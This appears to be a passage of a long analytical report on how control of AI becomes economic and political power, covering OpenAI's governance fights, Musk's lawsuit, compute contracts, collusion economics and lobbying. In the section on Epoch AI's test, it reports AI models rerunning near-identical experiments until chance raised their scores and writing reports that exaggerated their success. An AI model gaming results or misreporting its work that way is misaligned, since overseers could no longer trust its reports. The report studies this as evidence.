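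Two years later they needed far more money. In July 2017, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should grow from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that building artificial general intelligence, or AGI, might take up to $10 billion in hardware. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Emails that OpenAI (2024) published show that the founders agreed that summer to consider a for-profit company, then argued about who would control it.

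Musk wanted to be chief executive and, according to Shivon Zilis, the go-between, would not accept less than 50% to 60% of the equity. He proposed to appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. He would "unequivocally have initial control", but the board would grow to 12 or perhaps 16 members, and his share of the votes would then fall to a quarter.

This was a promise to give up power later, and the voting rules made it hard to rely on. Any new director would need the consent of all but one of the existing directors, so Musk's four appointees could have kept the board at seven indefinitely by voting together. His partners could not have made him keep his word, though he may well have meant it, and he added that boards of sensible people almost never come down to a decisive vote.

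Brockman and Sutskever came close to accepting, but on 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that the plan could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", but they thought it a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator instead. Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because once OpenAI was truly on its way to AGI, "the company will be much more important than any individual".

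That sentence describes nearly the same situation as C growing from 5 to 8. In 2017, few people could do the research, and Musk needed the ones he had. Brockman and Sutskever expected this to change as the technology improved, and refused to sign while they still could. They also admitted that they had nearly accepted the terms because they were thinking about the financial return in two or three years, much as an impatient A might accept 43% for a year.

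They also challenged Altman in the email, asking why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, whether AGI was truly his main motive, and how it connected with his political goals. But they credited him with acting as a "genuine counterbalance" to Musk, and thought the nonprofit had succeeded because both men were in it.

Musk answered within ten minutes that discussions were over. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he would be a fool paying for their start-up. He too worried that his partners would leave with the gains, and that worry seems reasonable.

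### Musk's departure

The two sides spent the autumn trying to protect themselves from each other. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk asked for two more board seats, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time, and an agreement not to recruit each other's staff. Brockman and Sutskever never agreed. They doubted that a nonprofit could raise enough money and thought the deal would leave Musk free to start a competitor.

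In November 2017, Brockman wrote of Musk in his private journal that "the true answer is that we want him out," but also that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him. The founders privately considered removing Musk from the board and decided against it, partly because Sutskever thought it would be immoral. The model leaves out this kind of restraint. The founders also had practical reasons for caution, because Musk said he had provided about 70% of the cash donations and could build a rival inside Tesla, his car company.

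Musk proposed instead that OpenAI join Tesla, which would have given it an immediate budget of a billion dollars, but the staff did not want to work there. On 31 January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google", and the next month he resigned as co-chair. He chose to leave a group that would not give him control, and in 2023 he founded xAI to compete with it.

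### Microsoft and the need for compute

OpenAI still needed compute after Musk left. In March 2019 the nonprofit set up a "capped-profit" company that limited investors' returns and left the nonprofit's board in control. Musk declined OpenAI's offer of equity. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and had committed about $13 billion by 2023, for what PC Gamer describes as a nearly 50% share of the for-profit subsidiary.

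Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board and no vote on who ran the company. Formally, it was a supplier and investor with a large claim on future profits. But OpenAI relied on Microsoft's computers to train and run its models, and Microsoft had a licence to use much of the technology. That reliance and the licence would give Microsoft influence if the directors and the staff fell out.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

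By November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. On the 17th, Sutskever and three outside directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They also removed Brockman as its chair, and he resigned from the company the same day. The directors said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples.

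Four of the six directors had expelled the other two, but their majority on the board did not give them the power to settle the dispute. Within three days, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and reinstated the two men. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured the employees of jobs for everyone. Sutskever also signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

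Microsoft's offer solved a collective action problem for the staff. An engineer who resigned alone would have lost a salary and achieved nothing. With a job waiting, each had much less to lose by signing, and a letter with hundreds of names showed the rest that they would not be leaving alone. The letter also left the directors in charge of an organisation that might soon have no staff. On 21 November, OpenAI announced that it had agreed in principle on Altman's return. He came back after the board that had ousted him was replaced, as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* notes, and only D'Angelo kept his seat.

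Many employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been preparing to let them sell shares to outside investors at a valuation of around $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Altman himself held no direct equity. Some of the staff who signed the letter were probably protecting their money, but the letter does not prove it, because people who admired Altman, were angry at a board that would not explain itself, or did not want to be the only one in the office who had not signed would also have signed.

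The directors' motives are also in dispute. Toner later said Altman had for years withheld information from the board and misrepresented what was happening at the company. Many outsiders assumed the directors had acted because they feared OpenAI was moving too fast. OpenAI's new board hired a law firm to review the events, and the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or finances. It found that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

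Selectorate theory explains only part of this. Six directors had the formal right to choose the leader, but his real winning coalition was the staff and the main supplier of compute and money. The theory also attributes loyalty to supporters' fear that the leader can easily replace them. OpenAI's researchers had little reason for that fear when they stood by Altman, because nobody could quickly replace 700 of them and a very rich company was ready to employ them all.

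### The 2025 restructuring

The capped-profit structure still limited what investors could earn, and OpenAI wanted to raise much larger sums. In December 2024 it proposed that the for-profit company run the business and the nonprofit turn to charitable work. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all.

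OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and it no longer capped investors' returns. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the equity, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. In January 2026 OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion.

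The Foundation's control comes from its right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors, not from its share of the equity. The directors in 2023 had comparable legal authority over the company and lost it in less than a week once the staff and Microsoft opposed them. A richer foundation could hold out longer, but it could not run the company without engineers or compute.

### Musk's lawsuit and the rival accounts of motive

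Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in a federal court in California on 5 August 2024. At trial, he claimed they had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. He sought hundreds of billions of dollars in damages from the defendants, who included Microsoft. He also wanted Altman off the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, as Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports.

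Musk and OpenAI each accuse the other of using a shared ideal as cover for private gain. Musk says he gave money to a charity and the others turned it into a business without telling him. OpenAI says Musk agreed to a for-profit company in 2017, left because he could not control it, and sued to slow down a competitor of xAI.

The documents weaken both sides' accounts. Musk cannot easily claim that he opposed any for-profit arm, because he had one registered in September 2017 as a proposed structure for OpenAI. He had also suggested an ordinary company alongside the nonprofit as early as November 2015. Brockman wrote in his journal that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting a for-profit without him. OpenAI replies that Brockman was considering what would happen if they accepted Musk's terms and later broke them, and that they never accepted. The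 surrounding text makes this reading plausible, but it also shows a wish to be rid of Musk well before he resigned.

Money and ideals are hard to separate in either case. OpenAI says Musk wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars and spoke of his children controlling AGI. These claims come from his opponents' recollection, whereas Brockman and Sutskever's admission about financial returns was written at the time, to Musk himself. Midway through the trial, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. OpenAI Leaves Both Sides Bruised* (2026) summarised Max Chafkin's view that both sides were giving up the moral high ground. Still, the partnership could fail without greed on either side, because each thought the other might one day control AGI and no available promise could rule this out.

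The court dismissed Musk's claims against OpenAI without deciding who was right. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused OpenAI's request to end the case before trial, according to Law360. After a three-week trial, a nine-person jury took less than two hours on 18 May to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims the same day. Fortune (2026) reported that she said substantial evidence supported the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss "on the spot".

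Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Decoder (2026) confirms that the jurors answered questions only about timing, not about the allegations themselves. Musk must overturn the finding that he waited too long before a court can rule on whether his former partners broke their promises to him. In a separate case, xAI accused OpenAI of poaching its engineers to obtain trade secrets. A lower court dismissed that suit, and in August 2026 xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the dismissal (MLex, *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case*, 2026).

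## How does control of AI become economic power?

Musk could found a competitor after leaving OpenAI because he was rich enough to pay for one, which hardly anyone else is. A company usually earns large profits from a new product only until others copy it, so a frontier AI developer's economic power depends on how hard it is for newcomers to catch up. It also depends on how much of its income the developer must pass on to suppliers.

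### What a newcomer would have to buy

The largest barrier to entry is compute. Anthropic's total compute bill, for both training models and running them for customers, was $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). At that rate, the company spends $480 million, the cost of training Grok 4, about every eight days.

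A newcomer with enough money would still have to wait, because suppliers sell capacity years before they deliver it. Anthropic has committed between $542 billion and $567 billion to future compute and infrastructure. Some of the contracts run for 20 years, and some may not begin until 2031. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts the obligations differently and finds seven contracts worth $630 billion. Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that total, and this $441 billion equals more than nine years of revenue at the second quarter's pace. Revenue grew from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion a year later, but Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that customers can leave at any time.

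Chips and other equipment make up around 80% of the cost of a data centre. Anthropic has mostly left that expense to the cloud companies it rents computing capacity from, but it now plans to equip some sites itself. Partners will supply the land, buildings and power. Its lease payments under this plan come to $125.2 billion over five years.

Skilled staff are scarce too, as Microsoft's 2023 offer to hire everyone at OpenAI suggests. Money can attract them, but they also want compute, so a company without chips will struggle to recruit them.

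Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of a market. A monopoly scores 10,000, and under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Nvidia's 83% share of the AI chip market contributes nearly 6,900 by itself. The market for AI models is less concentrated. Menlo Ventures surveyed 495 US business decision-makers in November 2025 and estimated that Anthropic receives 40% of what companies spend on language models, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. That share would add 1,600 to the index. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so its estimate should be treated with some caution. Menlo put Anthropic's share at 12% in 2023, and the share could presumably fall as quickly as it rose.

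### Who pays whom

Anthropic's ties to its suppliers are the best documented, because it and several of its partners have to file accounts with the US securities regulator. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell it computing capacity, own part of it, compete with it and buy its products. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum Anthropic owes each of them. It owes this whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as they deliver it. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* traces the money that goes from the suppliers to Anthropic. The table also draws on Forlini and, for Google's pledge, on the website Catenaa.

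| Company | What it provides | What Anthropic owes it | What else it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Cloud capacity, and $8 billion lent from 2023 to 2025 | At least $110.0 billion | Nonvoting shares in place of the loan, and an option to invest up to $5 billion more |
| Google | Cloud capacity, its own chips, and up to $40 billion if Anthropic meets certain targets | At least $121.3 billion | Shares |
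| Microsoft | Cloud capacity and an investment | At least $44.9 billion | Shares |
| SpaceX | Use of its Nvidia chips through 2029 | Up to $120.5 billion | A large customer for its chips |
| Broadcom | Equipment, and up to $42 billion in financing | Payments for the equipment | A large customer for its equipment |

Businesses pay Anthropic to use Claude, its AI model, and in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent about 48 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute. Part of that went to cloud companies, which buy many of their chips from Nvidia, and Nvidia pays TSMC to make them. SpaceX is an unusual part of this chain of payments because Musk, who runs it, also founded one of Anthropic's rivals.

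In one of the more roundabout arrangements, a separate company borrowed about $35 billion, bought chips from Google and leased them to Anthropic. Anthropic's rent should repay the lenders, and Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of the debt in case it does not. Broadcom therefore has a strong reason to want Anthropic to keep growing.

Shareholders have already gained a great deal on paper. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, more than twice what it had lent. Estimates put Amazon's stake in the mid-to-high teens of percent, worth roughly $135 billion to $160 billion at that spring's valuation. Yet the shares Amazon receives for its loans carry no ordinary vote, and its influence over Anthropic comes mainly from the computing capacity it supplies. Anthropic warns investors in its filing that its cloud suppliers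 could put their own computing needs first and learn things about its business that help them compete against it.

### The Federal Trade Commission's report

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, had raised similar concerns in a January 2025 staff report. The staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, in which the cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total. The FTC quoted its then chair, Lina Khan, as saying that such deals could "create lock-in", deprive start-ups of what they need to build AI and reveal sensitive information. The staff also thought the partnerships might affect other firms' access to engineering talent, according to MLex's *US FTC issues report on AI partnerships, investments study* (2025).

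Tom's Hardware's *The FTC is concerned about Big Tech-AI startup partnerships* describes one concern as circular spending, in which a developer spends an investor's money on the investor's own services. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on computing that costs the cloud company $6 billion to provide. The cloud company has in effect bought $10 billion of shares for $6 billion. A start-up that competes with the developer gets no such deal, and an independent cloud company cannot easily win the developer's business.

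The sums are now too large for this description to fit. Amazon lent Anthropic $8 billion, and Anthropic now owes Amazon at least $110 billion. Anthropic will have to get most of that from customers or other investors. The two companies also depend on each other, since a cloud company that builds data centres for one enormous customer has a serious problem if that customer fails.

The report did not lead directly to enforcement. The commissioners voted to release it, but Ferguson disagreed with part of it in his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which a second commissioner joined. Ferguson became chairman three days later, when the administration changed. That August, the law firm Troutman still considered the report's significance uncertain in its review, *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025).

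### When can rivals keep prices high together?

Companies with so many ties might compete less aggressively with each other. Whether this would be profitable depends on how many companies there are and how much they value future profits.

Suppose n equal firms sell the same product. If they all charge what a monopolist would, they share a yearly profit of P, and each gets P/n. A firm that charges slightly less takes every customer and earns almost P for one year. The others then cut their prices too, and nobody makes a profit again. Let δ, the discount factor, be what a firm would pay today for a dollar of profit next year. A firm that keeps to the high price expects

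P/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = P / (n(1 − δ)).

It has no reason to cheat if this is at least P, which holds when δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. The discount factor must be at least 0.5 with two firms, 0.67 with three, and 0.9 with ten. Each firm must be more patient when there are more firms, because it would gain more by cheating.

If three firms share a profit of $12 billion a year, each can earn $4 billion a year by cooperating or take the full $12 billion once by cheating. At a discount factor of 0.7, cooperation is worth $13.3 billion to each firm, so the high price can last. At 0.6, it is worth only $10 billion, so at least one firm will cheat.

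The discount factor also reflects the chance that the market will survive in its present form. If interest rates alone would make it 0.95, but each firm sees a 40% chance that a breakthrough will end the contest within a year, it falls to 0.57, which is too low for three firms to keep prices high. Secrecy makes it even harder to keep prices high, and AI developers negotiate many of their large contracts in private. If the others need two years to notice a price cut, three firms need a discount factor of 0.82.

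A shortage of chips could make collusion easier or harder. A developer already using all its compute gains little by undercutting its rivals, since it cannot serve their customers. But if its rivals have no spare compute either, they cannot punish it by flooding the market. The formula shows when collusion could last, but it is not evidence that any firms have colluded.

### The light-bulb cartel

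Phoebus, a cartel of light-bulb makers, solved several of these problems for a time. In January 1925 Osram, Philips, Tungsram and other leading manufacturers met in Geneva and divided the world market among themselves. General Electric took part through its international arm. They also agreed that an ordinary bulb should last 1,000 hours, although some companies had sold longer-lived ones before (Maier 2026, *Turning AI Into Light Bulbs*). Members had to submit samples for testing, and a company whose bulbs lasted too long paid a fine on a sliding scale.

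Testing made cheating harder to hide, and the fines made it less profitable. In the example with three firms and a discount factor of 0.6, a firm that cheats gains $12 billion and gives up $10 billion, so a fine of more than $2 billion would keep the cartel together.

Maier points out that the cartel's limit on bulb life had an engineering argument behind it. A hotter filament gives more light for the same electricity but burns out sooner, so every manufacturer has to balance efficiency against lifetime. But the cartel made one choice for everyone and punished anyone who preferred another. An agreement among AI developers on a common technical standard could be just as reasonable and still leave customers with less choice.

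The members of the Phoebus cartel had enough in common to make an agreement and enforce it for more than a decade, but they could not keep other companies out of the business. In the 1930s, cheap Japanese bulbs and Luma, a Scandinavian cooperative, undercut them. The Second World War ended the agreement long before it was due to expire in 1955.

### Cooperation, tacit coordination and collusion

A contract to buy chips or a minority investment in a rival is usually lawful cooperation, although regulators can challenge one that harms competition. Collusion is an agreement between competitors to fix prices, limit output or share out customers, and it is a crime in the United States and many other countries. Tacit coordination falls between the two: each firm watches the others and keeps its own price high because it expects them to do the same, without any agreement. US law generally allows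 this, since a court needs proof of an agreement to find that firms conspired.

The ties around Anthropic could make tacit coordination easier. A supplier that knows a rival's computing plans can guess when the rival will release a new model or have spare capacity to sell, and an investor with shares in several developers gains little from a price war among them. These ties are a reason to watch the market, but they aren't evidence of an agreement. The FTC's published concerns were about lock-in, access to inputs and sensitive information, not price-fixing. AI developers also keep cutting their prices, which a cartel would try to prevent.

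### Could one company pull ahead?

A company that left all of its rivals behind would not need partners in a cartel. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that a company could gain such a lead quite suddenly.

The argument is that people will increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI. Software developers already use it to find security flaws before attackers can. People can currently choose between companies for this defence, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for about two years, and Cotra considers ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeable. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months will mean a much larger gap in capability. Everyone else's systems might then be too weak to defend against the leader's. Police and armies would have to rely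 on that one company, or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons.

Cotra gives no figures for the gap, but if capability grows by a factor of g in a year, a lead of m months makes the leader g^(m/12) times as capable as the follower.

| Lead | Tenfold growth a year | Hundredfold | Thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.2-fold gap | 1.5-fold | 1.8-fold |
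| Three months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 5.6-fold |
| Six months | 3.2-fold | 10-fold | 32-fold |

Tenfold annual growth is a little slower than the growth in effective training compute estimated in early 2025. At that rate, a three-month lead is a 1.8-fold gap, which evidently does not stop customers from switching between developers. At thousandfold annual growth, the same lead is a 5.6-fold gap, equal to a nine-month lead at the tenfold rate. That would be a serious commercial advantage, but it is harder to believe that it would let a company overpower a country.

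That would require a longer lead or growth that keeps speeding up, as it would in an intelligence explosion. Suppose growth jumps from tenfold to thousandfold a year once a company's AI reaches some level, and the leader gets there three months before the follower. The gap widens from 1.8-fold to 5.6-fold over those three months, then stays there once the follower reaches the same level. The leader would also reach any later jump first, and the gap would widen again.

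The economic consequences could come before any military ones. A business can hardly do without the best AI if all its competitors use it, and a developer with no close rival could charge nearly as much as the business would lose without it. The developer could also stop selling the AI and use it to compete in its customers' markets. Among other remedies, Cotra proposes requiring developers to sell any model they use internally.

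### Is AI speeding up AI research?

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its study, published in November 2026, is the most detailed outside evidence so far. METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data.

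The main public evidence of acceleration is an index that combines many benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

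METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers therefore cannot check the report's central conclusion. The commercial reason is legitimate, and the redactions also show how much know-how an outsider would have to rediscover.

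If AI capability normally grows tenfold a year, a developer that makes two years of progress in one increases it a hundredfold. A three-month lead then amounts to a 3.2-fold gap in capability instead of a 1.8-fold one, but only if rivals don't speed up as well.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who did not work on the assessment, infers that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers far more than twice as productive. Their ideas are only one source of progress, since more training compute also improves the models. To double overall progress, better ideas would have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding ideas takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute stays fixed, labour must increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra then allows for ideas becoming harder to find and estimates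 a factor of roughly ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve.

The estimate rests on assumptions that could easily be wrong, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. But if it is even roughly right, newcomers face a further disadvantage, because Anthropic's researchers get this help from internal models that newcomers cannot buy.

### Can AI do the research alone?

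Speeding up researchers is different from replacing them. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could replace them. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after correcting for how much its method slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 made no useful improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both wrote reports that exaggerated their success, so a person would have had to check everything. Newer models, probably trained on the human paper, did better but still fell short.

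METR also judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. A company can gain a great deal from faster coding while people still choose the ideas and judge the results. But Epoch tested only one research problem, and developers have since released stronger models, so the test is better evidence about the middle of 2026 than about 2027.

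### Signs that no company has escaped its rivals

The rankings remain close. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) notes that the top two models on Epoch's capabilities index come from rival companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither did office work to the standard Epoch expects of its own employees. Google led another index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in late October 2026 but had lost first place by mid-November.

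Competition also comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best are Chinese and trail the leaders by some months. Todd (2026) argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that fierce competition from such models tends to keep prices below what AI is worth to its users. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about 13 each year. In January 2025, answering questions on a PhD-level science test at 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

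A developer therefore has to keep releasing better models to maintain its income, and the profits from each may disappear before they have paid for the data centres. This is a strong argument against permanent dominance under present conditions. The argument is weaker if research speeds up sharply, because an open-weight model six months behind would then be much further behind in capability than it is now.

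Prices and rankings also cover only what companies sell. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump in capability rather than a lasting acceleration, which becomes clear only when its internal models are included. A developer that began to pull ahead by keeping its best systems to itself could therefore look like one of several close competitors for some months.

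## How does economic power become political influence?

A legislature can tax a company, limit what it releases or refuse it permission to build, however far ahead the company gets. As a company earns more, it could lose more from a single law and can afford to spend more on preventing one. Bribery is a crime, so most of this spending goes through legal channels.

### Five channels

US law bars companies from giving their own money to federal candidates. Anthropic set up an ordinary political action committee (PAC) in April 2026, but its money has to come from employees, who can each give up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Super PACs have no limit on contributions. AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and political nonprofits before the 2026 midterm elections,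 according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The center, which campaigns for stricter rules on election money, traces the growth of such spending to *Citizens United v. FEC*, a 2010 Supreme Court decision that let corporations spend without limit on elections as long as they act independently of candidates.

Donors may get meetings with officials even when their donations don't change how those officials vote. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. The group told randomly chosen offices that these members were donors and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials made time for them three to four times as often when the office had been told they were donors.

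**Lobbying.** Lobbyists argue a client's case directly to officials. OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, while Meta spent about $24 million. Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by drafting text, supplying figures and counting votes. A cause without lobbyists may have as many supporters in Congress, but those supporters have less time and help to act on it.

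AI developers can gain political influence through their expertise. Officials who write rules for AI need to know what a safety test can detect and what it costs, and many of the experts work for developers. A company can give honest advice and still sway the rules by choosing which facts to share. Even METR, which evaluates AI models, had to leave most of its best evidence about Anthropic out of its public report.

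When staff move between companies and government, governments gain knowledge and companies gain contacts. Sriram Krishnan left the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and became a White House adviser on AI. In the other direction, Fortune reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had hired Dan Driscoll, a former Army Secretary, two months after he resigned from the Pentagon. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator fell by about 24% when that senator left office. The lobbyists knew as much about policy as before, so clients had evidently been paying for the connection.

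The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that exclusive procurement and land deals with the federal government keep power among a few AI firms. It gives no figures, but the argument is plausible because an agency that has built its work around one company's system will hesitate to punish that company. The government and its supplier can also depend on each other. During a public quarrel in June 2025, President Trump threatened to cancel Elon Musk's government contracts, and Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that NASA relied on to carry astronauts. Musk withdrew his threat within hours.

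### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry rather than the public. The best-known account is *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), in which the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Many economists had previously assumed that governments regulate to protect the public and sometimes do it badly.

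In this theory, politicians supply regulation and industries buy it. A government can give an industry subsidies, barriers against new competitors, limits on substitute products, and fixed prices. In return, the industry provides votes and resources such as campaign money and jobs. Consumers would outbid the industry if they acted together, but each loses too little to bother organizing, for the reasons Olson gave.

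Stigler's evidence included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new airline to start a major domestic route network since 1938. He also studied the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier loads if they had many farm trucks, or if their railways carried goods over long distances, on which trucks could not yet compete. The limits seemed to depend on the strength of the interested parties as well as the condition of the roads.

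Capture theory explains too much if any rule an industry likes counts as capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss argue that an investigator should show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards the industry, and that the industry intended and worked for this shift. Captured agencies can also lose their power. Congress deregulated air travel in 1978, although most large airlines opposed it, and later abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board.

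Regulatory capture in AI could produce either demanding licences that newcomers cannot afford or hardly any rules at all. Stigler's theory predicts that large developers will seek whichever is more profitable, so neither a company's support for a regulation nor its opposition is enough to show that the regulation would serve the public.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle described a common kind of political alliance in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban for moral reasons, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups did not need to meet or approve of each other. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to support the law, and the bootleggers had money to reward them for it.

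The commercial partner often cares most about the details. A ban on drinking would have served the Baptists better than a ban on selling, but it would have ruined the bootleggers. In 1977, Congress in effect required new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, while producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states wanted to keep their customers, who could otherwise have cut pollution more cheaply by buying low-sulphur coal from the west.

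AI safety rules have support from companies that sell AI models as well as from groups that don't. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and groups as different as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, none of which sells AI models, asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies. Anthropic, which does sell them, also supports regulation. When it gave $20 million to the advocacy group Public First Action in February 2026, it cited the dangers of misuse and of AI systems that escape their users' control (Anthropic, 2026).

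The group's priorities include export controls on AI chips and more public information about AI companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). Export controls might reduce a real danger, and they would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Yandle's analysis suggests looking at the details of each proposal. The bootlegger explanation would gain support if Anthropic backed a rule only in a form that burdened its rivals more than itself, and would be weaker if the company backed rules that burdened it as much as anyone. Anthropic's opponents also have moral supporters, such as people who believe that slower AI progress would delay cures for disease.

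### Fairshake and the stablecoin law

The AI industry's election campaigns copied a model from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC network, Fairshake, got most of its money from the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and from Andreessen Horowitz. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), a committee using this method raises a very large sum, spends it to punish candidates who favour strict regulation, and supports friendly candidates in both parties.

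Fairshake spent about $130 million on the 2024 congressional elections. It spent roughly $10 million on advertising against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and $40 million to defeat Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and a critic of crypto. Both lost. The advertisements rarely mentioned crypto, which few voters cared about. Fairshake also spent about $10 million each supporting two Democrats, Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin, who won Senate seats.

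The new Congress soon took up the GENIUS Act, a bill on stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The act requires issuers to hold a dollar of safe assets, such as cash or short-term government debt, for every dollar of tokens. The Senate passed it in June 2025 by 68 votes to 30, with 18 Democrats in favour, including Gallego and Slotkin. The House passed it in July by 308 to 122, and President Trump signed it on 18 July.

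Stigler's theory partly fits this case. A federal licence makes a stablecoin more respectable and keeps out issuers that cannot meet its conditions. But the law also gives customers new protections and bans issuers from paying interest, a ban that banks wanted because they feared losing deposits. In May, the bill had failed a procedural vote after Democrats expected to support it, including Gallego, demanded changes. Anyone who calls the law a case of regulatory capture must therefore show that the public needed a stricter law and that pressure from the industry prevented it.

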